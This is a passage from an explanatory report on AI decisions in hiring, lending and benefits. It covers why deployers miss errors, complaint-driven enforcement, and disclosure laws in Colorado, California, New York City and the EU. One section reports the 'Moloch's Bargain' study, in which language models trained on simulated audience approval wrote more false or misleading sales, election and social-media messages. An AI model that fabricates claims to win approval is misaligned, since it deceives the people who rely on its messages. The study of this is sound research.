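| Perfect notice, right office named, complaining made easier | 3% | $1.50 | $67 |
| Threshold | 4% | $2.00 | $50 |

Economists have long analysed law-breaking in this way. *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA* (Stansbury, 2021) applies the reasoning to US minimum-wage and overtime law. Most firms that the Department of Labor catches pay little more than the wages they already owed. A firm expecting the typical first-time penalty would have a financial incentive to comply only if it thought its chance of getting caught was at least 88%. This implies that getting caught costs only about 1.14 times what the firm gained, whereas *L* in the example is 25 times *b*. If the firm also had to pay damages to its workers, the threshold would fall to 47%. A large enough penalty can therefore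 make up for a low chance of detection, and Stansbury cites research showing that underpayment is less common in states with higher penalties.

The formula leaves out how badly the affected person was hurt. A rejection that ends someone's career counts the same as one that wastes an afternoon, unless the worse harm also raises *q* or *L*. The formula also omits conscience and reputation, which Stansbury sets aside too while accepting that they matter to many firms.

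Deployers also choose whole tools rather than individual behaviors, so a fault can persist without anyone deciding to keep it. An employer doesn't benefit from software that misreads dates, and loses good candidates because of the error, but keeps using the software because it saves time.

Finally, the formula treats each case separately, although one traced case can lead to a lawsuit or scandal over all of them. If *q* is 0.15%, at least one traced complaint is almost certain among 10,000 wrongful rejections, but the chance is only 14% among 100. If a single complaint could expose the whole practice, silence would protect a small employer much better than a large one, or than a vendor whose clients shared information with each other.

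### Errors the deployer never sees

An employer that loses good candidates to a date error would presumably want to fix the error, but may never discover it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that a lender can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and an employer can't observe how well someone it didn't hire would have worked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because outcomes, or "labels", are available only for people selected in an earlier decision.

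Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of the 600 default. The lender sees all 30 mistakes because each one costs it money. It then switches to a stricter model that would have refused 100 of the 600, including 15 of those who defaulted. With similar applicants the next year, the default rate falls from 5% to 3%, and the model looks like an improvement. The model also refuses 85 people who would have repaid. The lender may notice that it is lending less, but it can't tell from its new records how many of the extra refusals were mistakes.

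Hiring has the same imbalance. If screening software recommends someone who can't do the job, the employer finds out within weeks and may blame the vendor. If it rejects someone excellent and the employer hires another good candidate, nobody notices the mistake. Vendors therefore have more reason to avoid bad recommendations than wrongful rejections, even if nobody intends to harm applicants.

Testing the model may not reveal the mistakes either. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that researchers found that tests of credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresented the models' accuracy and fairness for everyone who applied. Researchers who study hiring from company records also lack outcomes for some applicants. The data behind *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) included the demographics of all applicants, but showed who got an offer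 only among those the firm had interviewed.

Lenders have a partial remedy called reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as estimating the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. But the estimates can repeat the original mistake. For the applicant with the wrong job date, for example, the lender would estimate the chance of repayment from people who really had just changed jobs.

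Another remedy is to compare the decisions of different decision-makers, since one loan officer might approve an applicant whom another refuses. This can recover some of the missing information, but it works less well if every lender or employer uses the same model.

Deployers can still detect some disparities between groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that acceptance rates for different groups don't depend on the missing outcomes. A lender can therefore see that it refuses one group twice as often as another, even if it can't tell how many of those refusals were wrong.

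Some deployers may also prefer not to look for their systems' errors. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that developers and deployers can use trade secrecy, or the fear that applicants will game the system, to avoid accountability for bad design. They propose treating lopsided errors as a warning sign. If a system made far more wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals, for example, its owner would have to disclose more about it or justify not doing so. This test is sensible where someone can measure both kinds of error, but lending and hiring records don't show which refusals were wrongful.

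### Training a model to win approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a language model learns only from an audience's approval. It used two small and now old models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the writing model on the messages most of the audience chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

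After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. A third model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. The writing models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate above 50% means that the audience preferred the trained model.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
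|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama and from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen. Encouragement of unsafe behavior in the social media posts increased too, but stayed below 2%. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

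Some of the falsehoods were small and useful. One trained model praised a watch case for its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentioned silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

Llama's 14% rise in misleading sales pitches is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the rate was the same before and after training. The near-tripling of Qwen's false posts is much harder to attribute to chance.

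El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of life stories. Llama's misleading pitches rose more clearly, from 2.44% to 3.58%. On average, however, election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Training for approval can evidently make a model more deceptive, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the task and the audience.

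When people compared pitches from Llama before and after training, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the result with simulated customers. But these people only said which description would make them more likely to buy. None of them received a product, so they had no chance to return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise made-up claims and so reduce the problem.

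In the threshold formula, *q* was zero because no simulated customer could discover a lie. The experiment therefore shows what selection can do when nobody complains, but it can't show how much complaints would have helped, because it had no version in which customers could complain. A real shopper eventually opens the parcel, but a recruiter choosing screening software never meets the people the software wrongly rejected, so the recruiter is more like the simulated customers than the shopper is.

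### When workers stop complaining

US labor enforcement offers decades of evidence on what happens when regulators rely on complaints. Workers' complaints led to about three-quarters of the investigations opened in 2008 by the Wage and Hour Division, which enforces federal minimum wage and overtime rules. In *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement*, Weil (2010) summarises studies he carried out with Amanda Pyles from 2005 onwards, in which they conservatively estimated that there were about 130 overtime violations for every complaint.

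Weil and Pyles also found no correlation between how common overtime violations were in an industry and how often its workers complained. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which also covers safety law, similarly found that compliance explained little of the variation in complaints. The Department of Labor's *Low Wage, High Violation Industries* dataset focuses on industries with low complaint rates and high violation rates.

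The complaints that do arrive are fairly reliable evidence about the workplaces they name. Weil reports that between 2003 and 2008, investigators found no violation in 21% of the cases that began with a complaint, compared with 31% of those the agency had chosen itself. But a lack of complaints from an industry is very weak evidence of whether its employers obey the law.

More recent surveys show that few workers complain even when they know who wronged them. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, found violations affecting 38% of the retail and food-service workers they surveyed. Of those affected, 26.5% complained to anyone, usually a manager, and 1.4% complained to a state or federal agency. If only complaints to an agency cost the employer anything, *q* would be 1.4%, well below the 4% threshold in the example, so knowing who is responsible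 may not be enough to stop the harm.

Some affected people stay silent because they fear punishment. *Compliance and the Complaint Gap* (Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 980 service workers in California. About a third of those who had used their paid sick leave said their employer then punished them, for example by cutting their hours or giving them worse shifts. Someone who has seen that happen to a colleague may decide not to report an unpaid hour.

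None of this shows that silence makes employers behave worse, because the same workplaces might have broken the law even if their workers had complained more. *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (2020) came closer to isolating the effect. Grittner and Johnson studied Secure Communities, which the US government introduced county by county between 2008 and 2013. Under the programme, local police sent immigration authorities the fingerprints of people they arrested, which raised the risk of deportation. Safety law didn't change, but Hispanic workers had more reason to avoid the government, including safety inspectors.

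The researchers compared workplaces across counties, industries and years, using the share of Hispanic workers to measure how much the programme mattered to each. They estimated that it reduced complaints by at least 18% and increased serious injuries by at least 16% in workplaces where all the workers were Hispanic, compared with those where none were. Inspectors also found more safety violations, which suggests that employers had cut back on safety. Neither complaints nor injuries changed where workers had a union, which could help them complain anonymously. A later version, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), concludes that the results fit best with employers putting less effort into safety once workers became less willing to complain.

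Grittner and Johnson also found that complaints normally track harm more closely than the overtime research suggests. On average, workers complained more where injuries had been more common the year before. The relationship reversed only where many of the workers were Hispanic. Perhaps workers can more easily recognise a dangerous machine as a wrong than a miscalculated payslip.

The comparison with AI holds in that regulators and deployers learn less about harm when people stay silent, and a deployer that expects no complaints has less reason to prevent it. The comparison fails in two ways. First, the Hispanic workers knew about the danger and were afraid to report it, while a rejected applicant may have little to fear from an employer but doesn't know what to report. A notice about the software could help the applicant but would not have helped the workers. Second, the employers in the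 study probably knew that they were neglecting safety, whereas an employer renting software may not know that it misreads dates. If no one complains, such an employer will keep using the software but won't deliberately make it worse.

### Pressure that needs no complaint

Developers sometimes catch harmful behavior themselves. Amazon built software to screen CVs, tested it, found that it was biased against women and scrapped it. Cofone and Strandburg use the case to illustrate how algorithms can hide discrimination, but it also shows that a company can discover the problem without hearing from a rejected applicant. Amazon had an unusual advantage because it was both developer and deployer, so the bias would have narrowed its own hiring pool.

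Developers can also refuse to let customers train a model for a risky purpose. When El and Zou tried to repeat their election experiment on one of OpenAI's models, the company's system rejected the training job because it blocked election-related content. They met no such block for sales or social media.

An employer buying software from someone else can test it too. One simple test is to run the CVs of its best current employees through the software and see whether it recommends them. If several of them write dates in the format that the software misreads, the employer will spot the fault before the software rejects any applicants. This gets around part of the selective labels problem, because the employer already knows how well these people work. The employer won't learn much about how the software treats applicants unlike anyone it has hired, and those may be the people the software treats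 worst.

Courts and insurers can raise *L*. SafeRent accepted limits on its tenant scores after a lawsuit, but the lawsuit began with an applicant who already knew about the screening service. An insurer covering a software vendor against discrimination claims would have a reason to ask for test results before setting a premium. But the premium depends on the claims the insurer expects to pay, so harms that nobody traces won't raise it. Courts and insurers can multiply the effect of attribution, but they don't fully replace it.

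A complaint about a decision can also lead to changes in the system behind it, even if the complaint doesn't mention AI. Suppose a benefits office normally receives 40 appeals a month, but gets 90 in the month after it installs new software. The manager can connect the rise to the software even if no claimant mentions it. This works if people appeal quickly, the number of appeals was steady beforehand, and the office installed the software everywhere at once. If the office introduces it gradually, or a vendor updates it without telling anyone, the rise is much harder to connect to its cause.

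These pressures are most useful against faults that also hurt the deployer, for example by making it lose good candidates or spend staff time on appeals. They are weaker when the deployer benefits from the harm. An insurer that wrongly stops paying for nursing care saves money on every patient who doesn't appeal, so testing its software more carefully might reveal those savings without giving it a financial reason to fix the errors.

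### Blaming an AI that wasn't there

Workday's argument about employers that had not switched on its AI features shows how easily applicants could blame AI for a decision it didn't make. Mistaken blame weakens deployers' incentive to drop harmful behavior, because they can lose money over it even when they do nothing wrong. Suppose that a deployer without the harmful behavior still faces a probability *r* of losing *L*. Dropping the behavior then saves an average of only (*q* − *r*) × *L* per case, so keeping it is more profitable when *b* is greater than that amount. If *b* is $2, *L* is $50 and *q* is 5%, an employer that faces no mistaken accusations saves $2.50 per case by dropping the behavior and gives up $2. If *r* is 2%, the employer saves only $1.50, so keeping the behavior is more profitable.

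No one knows how often people wrongly blame AI, and investigators can correct some mistakes before they cost anyone $50. But checking takes time, and a recruitment office that has looked into twenty accusations about software it didn't own may answer the twenty-first with a form letter, even if it has since installed a system that rejected the applicant.

An applicant who complains of unfair rejection by AI may also be mistaken only about the AI. If a prejudiced recruiter turned down a qualified applicant, the employer can truthfully reply that no AI was involved and close the complaint, and the recruiter can continue screening applicants.

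## What do disclosure and notification laws require?

Laws in several US states and the European Union require organisations, or soon will, to tell people about some uses of AI that affect them. The duties differ mainly in when people are told and whether they have to ask. If job applicants knew which employers used AI, they would file fewer mistaken complaints against those that didn't.

| Duty | When the information arrives | What the person learns | Who gains most from it |
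|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-use notice | Before a decision | That the deployer will use an automated system | People who would not have suspected software |
| Post-decision notice | After an unfavorable decision | The system's part in it, and the person's rights | People who know they lost something but blame a human |
| Interaction disclosure | When a call or chat begins | That the other party is an AI | People whom a chatbot or agent contacts |
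| Right to ask | After a request | Which system, what data, how the deployer used them | People who suspect an AI but don't know whose |

Disclosure and notification laws give the least help to people who don't know they were harmed. A notice given before a system is used goes to everyone, so it can't show who lost out. A notice given after a decision sometimes can, if the law treats worse terms as an unfavorable decision. Someone who assumed an expensive loan was at the going rate might then learn that similar borrowers got better offers. But a person who never saw a job advertisement because software showed it to others gets no decision notice.

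### Which decisions count in Colorado and California

Colorado and California will start applying rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) on 1 January 2027. The two states define ADMT differently. Colorado's rules come from *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. California's are regulations under the state's consumer privacy act.

Colorado law defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as software that processes personal data to produce output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The main duties apply when the software "materially influences" an important decision, meaning that its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

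California's test is harder to meet. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the software must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning the business decides without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, complained, correctly, that Colorado's threshold is "significantly lower" than California's. The difference could determine whether most applicants are notified. In the Resume Genius surveys, most hiring managers used AI to screen applications, but few said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. If those managers answered accurately, California's rules would not cover most of the screening that Colorado's could.

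| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Deployers of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above a size or data threshold, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue |
| Test | Output materially influences the decision | Software substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Areas | Jobs, education, housing, lending, health care, insurance, essential government services | The first five of these |
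| Before the decision | Short notice, which can be a public link | Detailed notice when or before the business collects the data |
| After a refusal | Explanation within 30 days, without a request | Explanation on request |
| Challenge | Correction of facts; human review where "commercially reasonable" | Opt-out beforehand or human appeal afterwards, with exceptions |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Privacy agency and attorney general |

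Colorado's act covers less than its list of areas suggests. Insurers already subject to the state's law on insurance algorithms count as compliant, and most organisations subject to federal health-privacy law need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. A patient whose insurer used a tool like nH Predict might therefore learn nothing about the tool's part in a particular refusal. The act also excludes fraud-prevention technology and advertising. A benefits agency with a system like Michigan's MiDAS could try to use the fraud exclusion, though that exclusion seems meant for identity checks and similar controls, not for accusing claimants of fraud.

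### What the notices contain

A Colorado employer can meet the duty to give notice before use with a prominent link on its application page. The notice must state that the employer uses covered ADMT in the decision and explain how to get more information. In California, the notice must also cover the types of personal information that affect the output, how the business uses the output, what part a human plays, and what happens to people who opt out. A careful reader would learn much more from the Californian notice, but people receive it before they have a reason to care about it.

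Colorado requires the detailed notice later, within 30 days of an unfavorable decision. The deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it, and state the person's rights. This is almost the reverse of the federal credit notice, which gives reasons but can leave out the model. Colorado lets lenders combine the two notices, so a refused borrower there could get both in a single letter.

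Colorado's notice duty also covers offers with materially less favorable terms than "similarly situated consumers" received, if those terms are likely to limit the person's access to the service. A borrower who accepted such an offer would get a notice even if they had suspected nothing.

The recipient can then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data behind the decision. This addresses a problem for the applicants in *Mobley*, who did not know which employers had switched on Workday's AI features. However, the deployer has to pass on only what the developer has supplied, and it can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it has done so.

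The person can also have wrong facts corrected, such as the bookkeeper's four-year gap, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". To challenge those, the person has to ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and must consider the primary evidence rather than just defer to the software.

In California, people can ask a business what the system was for, how it processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. Businesses do not have to send a letter automatically after a refusal. Businesses must let people opt out of automated decision-making technology or appeal to a human, but Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring software used only to assess ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An applicant who doubts that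 the software works would need evidence held by the employer.

### Notice instead of a duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which was more ambitious than its replacement but never took effect, would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026), the legislature dropped that duty along with the risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to industry pressure, a lawsuit, and the governor's worry about a "complex compliance regime".

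The 2024 law would have required deployers to look for discrimination even if nobody complained, whereas the new one requires them to inform people, who then have to find the discrimination themselves. Existing discrimination law still applies. The new act divides liability between deployer and developer according to fault, and voids contracts that shift either one's liability for its own discrimination to the other. A notice that names the developer could therefore help an applicant sue the right company, if the applicant can find evidence of discrimination.

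Much of the argument over the detailed rules was about when to presume that software had influenced a decision. The state's October draft presumed material influence when a decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and the decision was "consistent with the outcome" the output pointed to. The deployer could rebut the presumption with evidence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer might reach the same conclusion independently.

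If software and a recruiter each reject 90% of applicants, and neither influences the other, they will still agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so agreement alone is weak evidence of influence. But only the employer knows how the recruiter decided, so requiring applicants to prove influence would return them to the position they were in after *Mobley*. If a presumption of influence is mistaken, the employer must send a letter and perhaps conduct a human review. That seems a modest burden, though it adds up for a company with thousands of applicants.

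The Chamber also objected to naming the sources of personal data. The October draft would have required deployers to name particular data brokers, schools and employers. Crenshaw called this infeasible for companies with many suppliers and proposed categories such as "public records" instead. Given only a category, the borrower with the wrong job date might not know to write to the payroll company.

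The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US nonprofit, by contrast criticized the drafts as too lenient. Its counsel Kara Williams testified on 26 October that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". In July, EPIC had already asked the state to close loopholes in the act itself.

On 19 November the attorney general adopted the rules, without the narrow test the Chamber wanted. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. If the software produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or while deciding, the state presumes that the output mattered to the decision. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager interviews candidates, studies their work samples and also sees their scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence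 of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

Useful evidence includes an independent review of substantial other information, enough time for that review, and decisions that differed from the software's output. According to Staney, the rules were adopted but not yet final as of 3 December.

The employer is the first to judge whether it can rebut the presumption. If it decides that its recruiters reviewed everyone properly, it sends no letters, and a rejected applicant has no way to know that the employer made a judgment they could question.

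### Who would notice a missing notice?

An applicant who never receives a notice is unlikely to complain that it is missing, because the notice is how they would have learned that an AI was involved.

Colorado makes this worse by letting only the attorney general enforce its law, so applicants can't sue over a missing notice. If the attorney general thinks a violation is curable, the deployer gets 60 days to fix it before facing a lawsuit, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Deployers must keep records for at least three years, which would let investigators check employers that nobody had reported. But the legislature gave the law department only $46,190 for this in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time post. That would not pay for many inspections, although the department can also use its existing staff. From January 2028, the department must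 report each year how many cases it brought and how many cure periods it offered.

For now, the attorney general can't enforce the act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The order also covers any law replacing the 2024 one in that legislative session, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, which quotes its terms. The attorney general may not begin an investigation into violations "that occurred or may occur on or before 14 days after" the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Staney reported on 3 December that the hold was still in place.

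Read literally, this would permanently shield some violations from the attorney general, not just delay enforcement. For example, if the court rules against xAI on 1 March 2027, the attorney general could never pursue employers for notices they owed from 1 January but failed to send up to 15 March.

### Other states, and AI callers

Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which the legislature passed on 1 May 2026, requires notices about automated employment decisions starting in October 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce this requirement. The bill also extends the state's discrimination statutes to automated employment decisions, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026).

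Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in recruitment, promotion or dismissal in a way that has the effect of discriminating. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes, regardless of how much it influences the decision. The statute refers to notice to an "employee", which leaves some doubt about whether applicants must be notified. People can complain to the state's human rights department and later go to court. New York City has required notices for some hiring tools since 2023.

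The main federal rule on AI callers generally requires them to get the recipient's consent, but not to disclose that the voice is an AI. It comes from a February 2024 ruling by the Federal Communications Commission that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers must also identify the business responsible at the start of the call. Recipients can sue for at least $500 per unlawful call, which is more than anyone can claim in Colorado for a missing notice. The ruling doesn't cover e-mail.

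States have filled some of this gap. California bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires a business using generative AI to disclose it if a consumer clearly asks, which helps only people who already suspect they are dealing with an AI. Colorado's new chatbot law requires operators to tell users they are interacting with an AI, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A homeowner who gets an unrequested email from a roofer's AI agent may not count as a user under this law.

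### Europe: what the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts systems by risk. High-risk ones include software for filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Four provisions give people information:

- Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.
- Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.
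- Article 50 requires developers to design systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The information must arrive by the first interaction. Deployers have separate duties for deepfakes and some published text.
- Article 86 lets a person who has suffered a significant adverse decision ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

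The phrase "helps to make" is broad enough to cover a recruiter who reads every CV and also consults the score, a case that California's rules would exclude.

Most of the act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that year postponed the rules for these high-risk systems, including both parts of Article 26, to 2 December 2027. Article 50's interaction disclosure has applied since August 2026. It is less clear when Article 86 applies, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules but depends on them to define which systems are high-risk. A refused applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 could expect a dispute over whether it applied yet.

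Since August 2026, a European homeowner should learn from the first message that "Claire" is an AI. The duty falls on the developer, who might argue that it built the agent to help the roofer, not to talk to strangers. Article 50 does not cover the electricity customer whose account an agent closed by mistake, because the agent never interacted with the customer.

### The right to ask under the GDPR

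Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given Europeans the right to ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation made a significant decision about them solely by automated means, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". It has a month to reply, or up to three for complicated requests. It should also have told them that it makes such decisions when it collected the data. People can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

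Organisations can nearly always point to a human who took part in a decision, so they may argue that it was not "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, the credit bureau that had scored her, how it calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. Workday and Eightfold make much the same argument about employers. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could have asked only the bank, which did not know how the score worked.

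In February 2025 the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula did not meet this requirement. They suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to the authority or court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in access.

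Like any counterfactual, such an explanation could fail to reveal that the borrower's job date was wrong. But the borrower could also ask for the recorded data, see "four months", and object. A US adverse action notice leaves that figure out.

### One résumé under three sets of rules

Suppose the bookkeeper applies to a large employer that hires in Colorado, California and the EU. Software misreads the dates, gives the application 1.5 out of 5 and ranks it 212th of 400. A recruiter opens the file, glances at the score and clicks "reject" without reading the CV.

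In Colorado, the employer had to give notice before any of this happened, though a link on the careers page could be enough. Because the recruiter looked only at the score, the employer can't rebut the presumption, and it owes the bookkeeper an explanation within 30 days. According to Staney, it then has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the bookkeeper asks for a human review, the employer must confirm within 10 days and finish within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review. A reviewer who reads the CV will find an unbroken career, but the employer may have filled the job by then.

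In California, the recruiter's glance doesn't count as human involvement, because the recruiter analysed nothing besides the score. The employer therefore had to give the bookkeeper a detailed notice when or before it collected the application. It doesn't have to provide anything more unless the bookkeeper asks, and it will probably use the hiring exception to refuse an appeal.

In the EU, a court would probably treat the rejection as automated, since the recruiter relied entirely on the score. The SCHUFA case concerned a separate credit bureau, so it doesn't settle whether the same reasoning applies to software that an employer rents. However, European data protection authorities also disregard token human involvement. If the decision counts as automated, the employer should have disclosed this when it collected the CV, and must explain the logic on request. From 2 December 2027, it will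 also have to notify applicants under Article 26(11) of the AI Act.

In an otherwise identical case, the recruiter reads the whole CV, misses only the conflict between the dates and the score, and treats the score as one consideration among several.

| | Recruiter only glances at the score | Recruiter studies the CV and also weighs the score |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Notice before; explanation within 30 days | The same, unless the employer rebuts the presumption |
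| California, from 1 January 2027 | Notice before; explanation on request | Nothing under the ADMT rules |
| EU, GDPR, now | Notice when collecting the data; explanation on request | Personal data, including the score, on request |
| EU, AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Notice; explanation on request | Notice; probably an explanation on request |

In both columns, the misread dates could have kept the bookkeeper from getting the job. In the second column, an applicant in California would not be told about the software, and one in Europe would currently have to think to ask.

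A recruiter may also stop reading at number 40 of 400 ranked applications and never open the bookkeeper's. California's test seems to cover this case, since no human considered it. Colorado's act mentions ranking as a way to influence a decision, and *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (Pepper, 2026) reports that the August draft presumed influence when an output "constrains an option set". However, the 30 days run from "making the decision", so an employer that leaves the other 360 applications open indefinitely could argue that it hasn't made a decision on them.

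## Do people complain more once they are told, and what else does telling them do?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to tell applicants about some hiring software. This is the closest test of whether notices lead to complaints. The city received two complaints in the first two years. That isn't clear evidence that notices don't lead to complaints, because few applicants seem to have received a notice, and the law gave those who did few grounds to complain.

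### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 covers what it calls automated employment decision tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it and explains the rules in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

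The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The audit also doesn't have to cover age, the basis of the collective action against Workday.

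The notice can appear in the job advertisement, in a letter or e-mail, or on a general careers page. It must state that the employer uses a tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses, but it doesn't have to name it. Yet DCWP asks anyone who complains to supply the "name and type" of the tool. An applicant might find the name in the audit summary, if the employer has published one. Connecticut's notices will have to include the tool's trade name from October 2027, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

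New York City's AI hiring law applies only when a tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. The law would therefore apply to an employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each. It would no longer apply if the employer changed the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, although a low score could still keep someone from getting the job. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Applicants can't check because they don't see the weights.

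### Looking for notices from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for the notices and audits. Each student acted as a job seeker and spent up to 30 minutes on an employer's website and its pages on two job sites (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
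| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Some may have e-mailed their notices to applicants, which the students would have missed because they didn't apply for the jobs. An outsider can't tell these lawful explanations from a violation, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

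The students opened an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often still couldn't find them. Some apparent notices were statements that the company did not use such tools. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its software was not covered.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the rest of the city. But a longer search also found few audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The city appeared to keep no public collection of audits, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

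Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for audits and not published them. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, so publishing a bad audit is riskier than withholding it if nobody is likely to complain that it is missing.

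### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years. DCWP had received two complaints about hiring tools, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's complaint line. Three reached the right department, eight went to the state labor department, and in one the operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

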